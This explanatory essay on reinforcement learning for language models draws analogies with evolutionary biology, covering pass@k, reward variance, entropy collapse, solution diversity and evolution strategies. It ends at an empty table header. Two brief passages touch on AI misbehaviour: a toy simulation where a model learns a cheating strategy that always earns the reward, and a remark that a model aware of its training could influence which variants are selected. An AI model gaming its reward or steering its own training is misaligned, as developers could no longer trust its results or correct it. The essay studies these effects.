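Du and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to test directly whether training lets a model solve problems that the base model can't. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it took the most likely token at each step. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, which solved every problem at least once.

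| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved these problems almost a quarter of the time on a single attempt, so a group of eight rollouts would usually have contained a success for training to reinforce. The result is good evidence about what short training does on school mathematics, but weak evidence about a limit on what training can do. The researchers selected problems after only one miss by the base model, and 29 out of 29 is still compatible with up to about 10% of such problems being out of reach.

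Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's choices have to change. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran both models on the same partial answer and compared their most likely next tokens. When the tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

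The base and trained models disagreed at only about 4% of token positions, but using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Each substituted token also changed the text that the base model continued from, so the resulting answers were almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's own. In an answer of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 choices, and although the base model might make any one of them, it would be very unlikely to make them all.

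The most important single choice was the opening word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The later substitutions together contributed more, and simple rules could not replace them. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced "Wait" at certain fixed types of position, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training had apparently improved the model's choice of when to check, as well as how often it checked.

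The same experiment adds to the pass@k debate:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

As in the earlier comparison, the trained model's lead over the base model disappeared by 256 attempts. The combined method still did better than the trained model, although its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of the choices it learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that the combined method does not show that training created reasoning paths unavailable to the base model, because a limited number of samples can't reveal every path a model might take.

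### Problems that the base model did not solve

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* found that the effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 depended on whether the model had already been trained on written solutions. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After the model had been trained to reproduce correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that the written solutions had already supplied most of what the model could have discovered. Direct reinforcement learning was also unreliable early in pretraining, when some runs improved greatly and others not at all. On the harder MATH benchmark, direct reinforcement learning never caught up with training on written solutions.

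*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to models that use tools. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction, in this case searches. More attempts cannot always replace more rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model that doesn't know the answer has to search for the director's name first, then use that name in a second search.

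Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 new questions of this two-step kind. They sampled 64 attempts per question from both the base and trained models, with up to five searches per attempt. The trained model did slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but it solved more questions at least once in 64 attempts (81% against 77%). It solved five questions that the base model never solved and missed one that the base model did solve. Fine-tuning the same base model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions instead lowered the share solved in 64 attempts to 73%.

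The researchers take this as evidence that training extended the agent's capabilities, but five gains and one loss could easily be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On their mathematics test, the tool training had no net effect but still produced three gains and three losses, which gives a sense of the noise. The gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on expert solutions is better supported, since nine questions were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning.

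Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as *reweighting*, meaning that training made the base model's more successful strategies more common. Both models stopped gaining from extra searches after two rounds. The trained model turned two-step searches into correct answers more often, but it did not learn to make longer chains of searches.

The groups in which every rollout fails are the hardest case for reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training method around them. Each round has three steps:

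1. The developer samples up to 256 solutions for each problem and records how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
2. The developer chooses ten problems that take the model more than 32 attempts and ten that it fails to solve in 256. A stronger teacher model supplies worked solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them.
3. The developer trains the model with GRPO on a mix of problems that includes the hardest ones but leaves enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

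Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of the curriculum on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME and MATH problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts per problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

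The base models might have solved some of the 226 problems with another 256 attempts. The average gain is harder to explain as sampling error, but for Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. The curriculum also uses solutions from a stronger model, so its success does not show that selection alone can produce behavior outside the base model's range. Plant breeders do something similar when they cross a crop with a wild relative that has a useful gene, then select among the offspring.

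### How selection can pass the original range

Selection on standing variation can produce individuals unlike any in the original population. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for oil content. The original kernels contained about 5% oil, and after roughly a hundred generations the high-oil line contained around 20%. Many genes each have a small effect on oil content. No plant at the start had most of the favorable variants, but selection made each variant more common and sexual reproduction brought them together. New mutations probably also helped.

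Reinforcement learning can go beyond the variation in the model's original behavior in two ways. Each update changes the distribution that the next rollouts come from, so small improvements accumulate. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can combine behaviors it learned on different problems.

Suppose a hard problem requires ten correct choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. An easier problem needs just three of those choices, so the model solves it one time in eight, and 88% of groups contain a success. If training on this and other easy problems that need the remaining choices raises the probability of all ten to 70% each, the success rate on the hard problem rises to 2.8%, and 37% of groups contain a success. At 90% per choice, the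 success rate is 35%, and almost every group contains one. Training on easy problems could produce these gains before any rollout on the hard problem has earned a reward, provided that the choices carry over from one problem to another.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this kind of combination in a setting where they knew all of the base model's training data. They invented a grammar with 20 symbols and rules for replacing a symbol with a string. If the rules turn c into "ae" and a into "bc", a model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a" by reversing them. They trained a small model from scratch on long sequences of single steps, both expanding and shortening strings.

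They then gave the model long strings to reduce to one symbol, with a reward of 1 if its written steps had the right format and ended in the right symbol. The model could write only 256 tokens. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels based on how far a solution by single steps would exceed this limit. At the harder levels, the model could succeed only by finding a shorter solution.

The base model solved none of the 32 test problems in the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each problem. If all 32 had the same success rate, that rate would probably be below 0.01%. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. Its successful solutions contained *macros*, which combine several steps into one, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". It also learned to do separate reductions at the same time. The training data contained only single steps. The researchers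 checked every step against the grammar, so they could distinguish valid shortcuts from mistakes.

The model first became better at single steps. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at about 12,500, so a short experiment would have found only a better version of the base model's behavior. Difficulty also mattered, because the token limit favored shorter methods. Without the limit, the base model might have solved more of these problems by ordinary single steps, so the new ability was a more compact procedure, not a new kind of answer.

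Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but then leveled off, and most of the many shortcuts it produced were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failures. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among failures (75%) than among successes (50%). Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the two successful rollouts that contain it, as though the shortcut had helped.

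This explanation is incomplete because, over many fresh samples, filtered imitation shifts the response probabilities for a single prompt in the same direction as REINFORCE. In this example, imitating only the successes would also make the shortcut less common, since it appears in 69% of all rollouts. GRPO's advantage must therefore come from less noise in small groups, differences in how the methods weight prompts, or repeated training on old samples.

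Whether macros appeared also depended on what the base model had learned in pretraining. When the researchers made shortening steps rarer in the pretraining data, the model never reliably learned macros. Raising the share of these steps to that of a version that learned macros more readily, but with fewer of them in a row, did not help. The model needed practice with sequences of shortening steps before reinforcement learning could compress them. The standing variation therefore included the parts of the new procedures and some experience of using them together, although complete solutions were too rare to sample.

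Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on problems about simplifying logical circuits. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO. At four levels of difficulty beyond the token limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. All of the trained model's solutions used a valid macro. The model also used a related shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

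These results and those of Yue and colleagues are compatible if they concern different kinds of variant. A complete text is almost always new, just as nearly every sexually produced organism has a new combination of genes. The base model can usually already produce a correct answer to a school problem. A method can fall between the two, combining familiar parts in a way the base model almost never does. Whether training "goes beyond the base model" depends on whether a researcher counts texts, answers or methods.

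### Blind and informed variation

A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed them to a virus. If the virus had caused resistance, each culture should have contained a similar number of survivors. Instead, most had few and some had very many, because resistant mutants had arisen by chance before the exposure, and those that arose early had left many descendants.

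Samples from a language model are much more likely to contain a solution than random strings of tokens. The model has learned from human writing, and human authors have already discarded most of the useless combinations. Suppose a solution depends on ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Random choice would produce all ten about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, while a model that gives each a probability of one half would produce them about once in 1,000.

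This advantage depends on how well the reward agrees with the regularities in human text. In the first round of training, the checker has not yet scored anything, so the model's samples do not depend on the reward. They are useful to the extent that people write correct solutions, valid programs or whatever else the checker accepts. If a developer instead rewarded an arbitrary string of letters, the model's knowledge of mathematics would not help it find the string, and its variation would be nearly as blind as mutation.

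After the first round, the samples also reflect past rewards. Evolution likewise builds on what has worked, because new mutations arise in the descendants of organisms that survived. A language model can also use information in the prompt to guide its variation. Given a programming task and an error message, it can propose changes to the line that failed, whereas a bacterium has no comparable way to direct its mutations toward the gene that needs to change. Since a model's samples depend on what it knows, a model aware of its training could in principle influence which variants it offers for selection.

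## What happens to the variation as training continues?

Selection makes some variants more common and others rarer, so it uses up the variation it acts on unless mutation or migration supplies more. Reinforcement learning has the same effect. As a model becomes more reliable at a task, its rollouts earn more similar rewards, and each update has less variation to select from.

### Reward variance sets the pace

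The replicator equation gives the speed of improvement. Multiplying the growth of each action by its reward and adding up the results gives

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_a r(a)\,\pi(a)\,[\,r(a)-\bar r\,] = \mathbb{E}[r^2]-\bar r^{\,2} = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Ronald Fisher published the biological version in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", in which fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance.

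With a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the success rate J and the variance is J(1 − J). The variance is 0.25 when half of the rollouts succeed, but only about 0.01 when 1% or 99% of them do. Improvement is therefore slow while nearly every rollout fails, fastest when about half succeed, and slow again once nearly all succeed. The ordinary policy gradient strengthens this pattern because of its extra probability factor. With one right answer and one wrong one, its rate of improvement is 2J²(1 − J)². The table shows how long each stage takes with exact averages and very small steps. The time units are arbitrary, so times can be compared only within a column.

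| Rise in success rate | Time under the replicator equation | Time under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 47 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 47 |

Across many prompts, learning depends on the average of the variances on the individual prompts. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has a 50% success rate but learns nothing from any of them, so training can level off far below 100%.

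GRPO partly compensates by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In large groups, the rate of improvement then depends on the square root of the variance, so learning at a 1% success rate is about a fifth as fast as at 50%. Without the division, it would be about a twenty-fifth as fast. The division doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that more than half of all groups of eight have no successes if the success rate is below 8.3%.

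### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track variation in language models by measuring *entropy*, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. It is zero if the model always chooses the same token and 0.69 nats if it chooses between two equally likely ones.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. Smaller reports are consistent with this. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from 2026, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

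Cui and colleagues also found a formula that links accuracy R to entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data, but were the same for three training algorithms. After fitting them to the first 36 steps of a run, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. If the relationship holds until entropy reaches zero, accuracy cannot exceed b − a. They describe this as trading entropy for reward, but caution that the pattern may not be universal.

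Entropy can rise at some training steps. For a tabular policy, Cui and colleagues show that it falls when likely actions have high advantages and rises when unlikely actions do. In the earlier algebra problem, the three outcomes start with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. One step of exponential reweighting raises their entropy from 0.90 to 1.01 nats because the most likely outcome is a wrong answer. Once the wrong answers disappear, entropy falls to 0.56 nats if the two correct methods keep their ratio, or to zero if only factoring remains. In a test of a language model with 7 billion weights, likely answers had higher advantages throughout training, so entropy kept falling. The link between likelihood and advantage was strongest on easy prompts.

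A formula that fits both curves does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau, since accuracy and entropy could both level off as reward variance runs out. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by adding an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its initial level. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose higher than it did without the bonus. Accuracy can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Entropy alone is also a poor guide to performance, since its correlation with accuracy on other benchmarks ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions.

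Long training can also reduce the range of problems a model solves, with little improvement in its usual accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a mathematics model for 20 passes through the same problems. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16% to 64%. Most of the later updates therefore came from problems the model already solved reliably.

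In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, so the updates had no correct answers to reinforce and could only make wrong ones less likely. The trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

A model can also lose variation before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a programming model with 3 billion weights on written solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO. Before GRPO, the version with the most fine-tuning had the best pass@1 (18.7% against 15.1%) but the lowest entropy. During GRPO, its best pass@10 was 48%, compared with 81% for the version with the least fine-tuning. A fuller evaluation at the end gave a smaller difference, 55% against 60%. In a larger model that started with a success rate of at least 35%, the early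 advantage from more fine-tuning did not reverse, which fits the calculation about groups without successes.

### Losing answers that are equally good

Selection explains why wrong answers disappear, but training also reduces the variety of correct ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph so that no two connected points share a color. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions. After they trained a 3-billion-weight model, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, although every correct solution earned the same reward. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after one version of the training.

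Commercial models also concentrate on a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 coloring problems eight times each and gave a valid answer every time, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. The model wasn't compared with its version from before reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. In a closer comparison, *BODHI* (2026) found that models from four families that had reinforcement learning varied less between continuations with different meanings than models trained by distillation.

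Two processes can remove equally good answers. The ordinary gradient systematically favors the more common answer, while drift favors whichever one happens to appear more often in the samples. The AI safety research group Geodesic shows how they combine using a toy model with three possible actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. When the model uses exact averages instead of samples, the more common high-reward action increases its lead, as in the algebra problem.

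Geodesic then started 20 simulated runs with the two good actions equally likely and estimated each update from a limited number of rollouts. With exact averages, the two actions would have stayed equally likely. With small batches and large steps, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, because an action favored by chance in the first few samples gained a lead that later updates enlarged. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs.

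In a small group of rollouts, one correct method often appears more than another by chance. Suppose a model has two correct methods, each with a probability of 20%, and gives a wrong answer the other 60% of the time. In about 78% of groups of eight rollouts, one method appears more often than the other. The more frequent method then receives the larger update, even though the checker rewards both equally.

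The size of the lead depends on the constant difference in e⁻ᶻ that Barzdukas and colleagues proved, where z is an action's logit. In the algebra example, e⁻ᶻ starts at 10 for substitution and 3.3 for factoring, so factoring is three times as common. When factoring's value has fallen to 1, substitution's is about 7.7, so factoring is about 7.7 times as common.

In biology, a neutral variant's chance of taking over a population by drift alone equals its current share of that population. When the ordinary gradient is computed from exact averages, however, the less common of two equally good methods can never take the lead. This is closer to *positive frequency-dependent selection*, in which a variant does better because it is common. For example, some poisonous butterflies benefit from sharing the most common warning pattern because local predators have already learned to avoid it.

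Drift in GRPO also has a stopping point that biological drift lacks, because the model learns nothing from groups whose rollouts are all correct. Filtered imitation keeps training on whichever correct answers it samples, so the model can keep drifting after it stops making mistakes.

Chance can also affect which of two unequal strategies a model learns first. In another simulation, Geodesic gave the model an honest strategy that solves 80% of tasks and a cheating strategy that always earns the reward. When cheating was initially rare, the model learned the honest strategy first and switched to cheating only after much more training. With small batches, the model sampled cheating early in some runs and learned it sooner.

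### Selection among whole strategies

In another version of their experiment with Alice and Bob, Barzdukas and colleagues used 20 characters, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused the rest. After fine-tuning, no character dominated. GRPO on questions labeled A, D and F then selected the only character that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

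In a further experiment, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and neither had a name. The English reasoner answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and the Chinese reasoner did the opposite. After training with rewards only on questions labeled B, the share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from about 40% to at least 95% on both labels, although the reward did not depend on the language.

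Most of these contests are between characters with different rewards, so they test selection and not drift. One experiment includes a tie. Three characters answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers then trained the model on questions dated 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 characters answered. If these two had kept their ratio of three to one, the 2025 character could not have exceeded 75%, but it reached 81%. This is consistent with a growing lead, although the fine-tuned model may not have started with exactly the ratio in its examples.

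The 2026 character survived this stage and rose to 96% when training moved on to questions dated 2026. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero because none of the characters answered them. A variant that gives no advantage at first can therefore matter when the task changes, as happened with the stickleback gene that became common in freshwater lakes.

The characters are artificial, but *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar result in ordinary reasoning training. Training changed how often the model used each reasoning pattern, while the patterns' success rates stayed fairly stable.

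### Ways to keep variation

An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for being uncertain and, like mutation, keeps some probability on every variant, useful or not. Because most possible texts are useless, a large bonus can sharply lower the success rate. In theory, with a bonus coefficient α, the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the answer's reward. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and there are a million wrong answers for every right one, the success rate is 99.8% at α = 0.05 but only 2% at α = 0.1. Biologists call a similar effect the *error threshold*, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest sequence.

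Cui and colleagues saw this sensitivity. Coefficients of 0.001 and below barely affected entropy, 0.01 made it explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy. They did better by penalizing changes to the small fraction of tokens that reduce entropy most. For a 32-billion-weight model, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%.

A penalty for diverging from the base model resembles migration from an ancestral population, which keeps reintroducing the original variants. It preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers, but it limits learning most on hard problems. With a coefficient of 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by about 148, which raises a 10% success rate to 94% but a 0.1% success rate only to 13%. Cui and colleagues found that such a penalty stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy, and Aphale and Liu found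 that it did not rescue their low-entropy model.

Raising the *temperature* makes sampling more random by dividing every logit by a number greater than 1. An option with a 10% chance against a single 90% alternative has a 25% chance at a temperature of 2. This resembles a higher mutation rate, although it favors variants that already have a higher probability under the model. The added errors accumulate over a long answer. Suppose an answer needs 100 correct tokens, and each has a 99% probability against a single alternative. The chance of getting all 100 right is 37% at the normal temperature and about 1% at a temperature of 1.5. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) therefore recommends exploring early in an answer, where there is more uncertainty, and less later on.

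Larger groups of rollouts correspond to larger populations. In a diploid population of N individuals, which carry two copies of each gene, drift removes on average a fraction 1/(2N) of the genetic variation per generation. Likewise, using four times as many rollouts cuts the sampling variance to a quarter, at four times the compute. Larger groups also contain more rare successes. They reduce drift but not the ordinary gradient's bias toward the more common answer.

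A developer can also restart from an earlier version of the model. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this with research agents. When entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving, it resumes training from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with more pressure to explore. Applying that pressure from the start could interfere with learning from early successes. Lenski's team similarly froze samples of its bacteria and later restarted evolution from them. A reset discards the training done since the checkpoint, including anything useful the model learned.

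d'Aliberti and colleagues instead stored one example of every correct solution the model found and trained on all stored solutions equally often. This works like a seed bank, since a rare solution gets as much practice as a common one even if the model has stopped producing it. With a 0.5-billion-weight model, their main version raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a standard method and produced 1.9 times as many effectively different solutions. Achieving the same diversity with a base-model penalty usually cost accuracy, although the penalty did better on two kinds of problem where the base model already had varied solutions. Replay can only preserve solutions that the model has found, and it needs a checker that can tell when two answers are the same solution.

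## What does the gradient add after a sample has been selected?

Natural selection acts on whole organisms. A human child carries about 70 new mutations, and the number of children it later has doesn't show which mutations helped. Over many generations, sexual reproduction places each mutation alongside many different sets of others, and its average effect determines how far it spreads.

Training scores a whole rollout, often with a single 0 or 1, much as natural selection acts on a whole organism. Backpropagation then computes how a small change to each weight would change the probability of that text, and natural selection has no equivalent step for genes. Even for a model with billions of weights, this takes only a few times as much computation as calculating the probability itself.

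### How to repeat a text

All of this detail comes from the model and the text. The checker supplies only the advantage, a single number that multiplies the whole gradient. If one checker accepts a rollout because it ends in 117 and another accepts it because it contains the word "therefore", the two updates are identical as long as both checkers give it the same advantage. The gradient is the slope of the text's log-probability, so it specifies how to make the text more likely but contains no information about why the text succeeded.

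The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so for a 1,000-token answer the update is

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{1000} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token in the sample has the same advantage A. If the model assigned probability p to the token it sampled, the gradient for that token's logit is A(1 − p), and the gradients for the other tokens' logits sum to −A(1 − p). Unlikely tokens therefore get larger adjustments than likely ones, whether or not they were useful.

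Suppose the answer contains 950 routine tokens, 49 arbitrary choices of wording, and one decisive step that the model takes only 10% of the time.

| Kind of token | Number | Probability of each | Gradient for each logit, divided by A | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 99% | 0.01 | 27% |
| Arbitrary wording | 49 | 50% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Decisive step | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 3% |

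In a single rollout, only 3% of the adjustment goes to the decisive step, the one that solved the problem. The adjustments to arbitrary choices cancel out only when the developer averages over many rollouts, because those choices appear in failures as often as in successes. If the answer is correct exactly when the model takes the decisive step, the average gradient for that step's logit is 0.09. With 64 rollouts, the gradient for each arbitrary choice is a random error of about 0.02 in either direction. The decisive step stands out because it appears in many different contexts, as a mutation does in a sexual population.

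GRPO also divides the advantage by the length of the answer, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. Each token in a correct 100-token answer therefore gets ten times the weight of each token in an equally good 1,000-token answer.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, show how the credit reaches individual weights. A layer of the network multiplies a list of input signals x by a matrix of weights W. For one token, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is

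$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

where δᵢ is the rate at which the token's log-probability would rise if output i increased. If the input signal is 2 and δᵢ is 0.3, the gradient is 0.6. If the input was silent, the weight gets no adjustment for that token. The credit a weight receives therefore measures its influence on the words the model wrote, which can be large even for a digression.

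### Three learners, one question

A small example shows how much this information helps. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", and "yes" is correct. Each of its 1,000 weights multiplies an input signal of +1 or −1, and the sum of the products is the logit for "yes". The model starts with a 20% chance of answering correctly. The best update raises each weight whose signal is +1 and lowers each weight whose signal is −1. All three learners take a step of the same length as changing every weight by 0.001.

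The developer mutates the model by adding a random number to every weight, and keeps the result if the success rate rises. This is close to the oldest form of evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg described in the 1960s. Most of the 1,000 random changes cancel each other, so a mutation that is kept typically raises the success rate from 20% to 20.4%.

**Evolution strategies.** In the modern form, the developer creates N mutants by adding random vectors ε₁ to ε_N, scaled by a small number σ, to the weights θ. The developer scores each mutant and then moves the original model by a weighted average of all the random vectors:

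$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here α is the step size, and Zᵢ is the mutant's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. The update moves toward mutants that did better than average and away from those that did worse. With 30 mutants and a standard-length step, the success rate rises to about 22.9%.

With REINFORCE, the developer samples one answer. If it is "yes", the advantage is 0.8 and the gradient adjusts every weight to make "yes" more likely. If it is "no", the advantage is −0.2 and the update makes "no" less likely, which changes the weights in the same direction. Either answer gives exactly the best direction, and the success rate rises to 40%.

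The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives the cosine between each learner's step and the best step.

| Learner | Cosine, 1,000 weights | Success rate after one step | Cosine, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutation that survives | 0.025 | 20.4% | 0.000025 |
| Evolution strategies, 30 mutants | 0.17 | 22.9% | 0.00017 |
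| REINFORCE, one rollout | 1 | 40% | 1 |

The figures for mutation and evolution strategies also assume that the developer knows each mutant's exact success rate. A developer who had to estimate it by sampling would need about 20,000 answers from each version for a gain of 0.4 percentage points to be as large as the sampling error.

### Why the cosine is about √(N/d)

A random vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, but its component along any fixed direction, such as the gradient, is about 1 in size. Evolution strategies multiply each vector by its standardized score, which equals the vector's component u along the gradient if the reward is locally linear. In that case, the weighted vector has a component of u² along the gradient, which averages 1, and a perpendicular part with a typical length of √(d − 1).

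Averaging N of these vectors leaves the part along the gradient at 1, because those parts all point the same way. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, which reduces their length to √((d − 1)/N). When d is much larger than N, the cosine between the average and the gradient is therefore about √(N/d). *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) calculates that a model with 7 billion weights and 30 mutants moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit along the gradient. To reach a cosine of one half with a billion weights, a developer would need about 330 million mutants.

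*Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the best-aligned mutant is almost at right angles to the gradient unless the population grows exponentially with the number of weights, so taking only the best mutant doesn't solve the problem.

The yes-or-no question is an easy case for REINFORCE, however, because the model makes only one choice. Suppose an answer consists of 100 separate yes-or-no choices, each made by its own weights, and the reward is the share that are right. With 30 rollouts, the REINFORCE update has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the true gradient. The formula is the same as before, but d is now the number of choices in the text instead of the number of weights. Even with backpropagation, then, REINFORCE needs more rollouts to reach the same cosine when the text has more uncertain tokens.

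### Small mutations follow the gradient on average

Mutation and gradient descent nevertheless lead to the same place if the mutations are small enough. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They considered a single network whose weights all mutate at once by random amounts of scale σ. The procedure keeps a mutation only if the network's error, U, does not increase. Averaged over many runs, the weights x then follow

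$$\frac{d\langle x\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

This is gradient descent with a fixed step length. The filter rejects the half of mutations that point uphill. Among the survivors, sideways movements are equally likely in either direction, so they average to zero, while downhill movements all have the same sign. If the filter instead accepts harmful mutations with a probability that falls exponentially with the harm, the average path is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to σ². Ulf Dieckmann and Richard Law derived a similar equation for biological evolution in 1996, in which a population's traits climb the fitness gradient at a speed proportional to the variance of its mutations.

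Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a network with 90 weights that learned to reproduce a sine curve. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs closely matched it. The same was true of a deeper network with 7,489 weights, using an average of 100 runs. Under the rule that accepts some harmful mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

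The theorem describes the direction of movement but not the computation required. Under the strict rule, T mutations move the network about 0.4σT along the gradient and about σ√(dT/2) sideways. If the gradient keeps the same direction, movement along it exceeds the sideways movement only after about πd mutations, which is about 280 for the small network and more than three billion for a model with a billion weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient's direction in one pass.

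The proof also covers only the simplest case, in which a single network mutates and each mutation is accepted or rejected. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated methods, such as those in which networks exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### Training large models with 30 mutants

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 mutants per step, although by this reasoning evolution strategies should be useless for language models. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more to train networks with at most a few million weights. The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the methods evaluated the same total number of answers.

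| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
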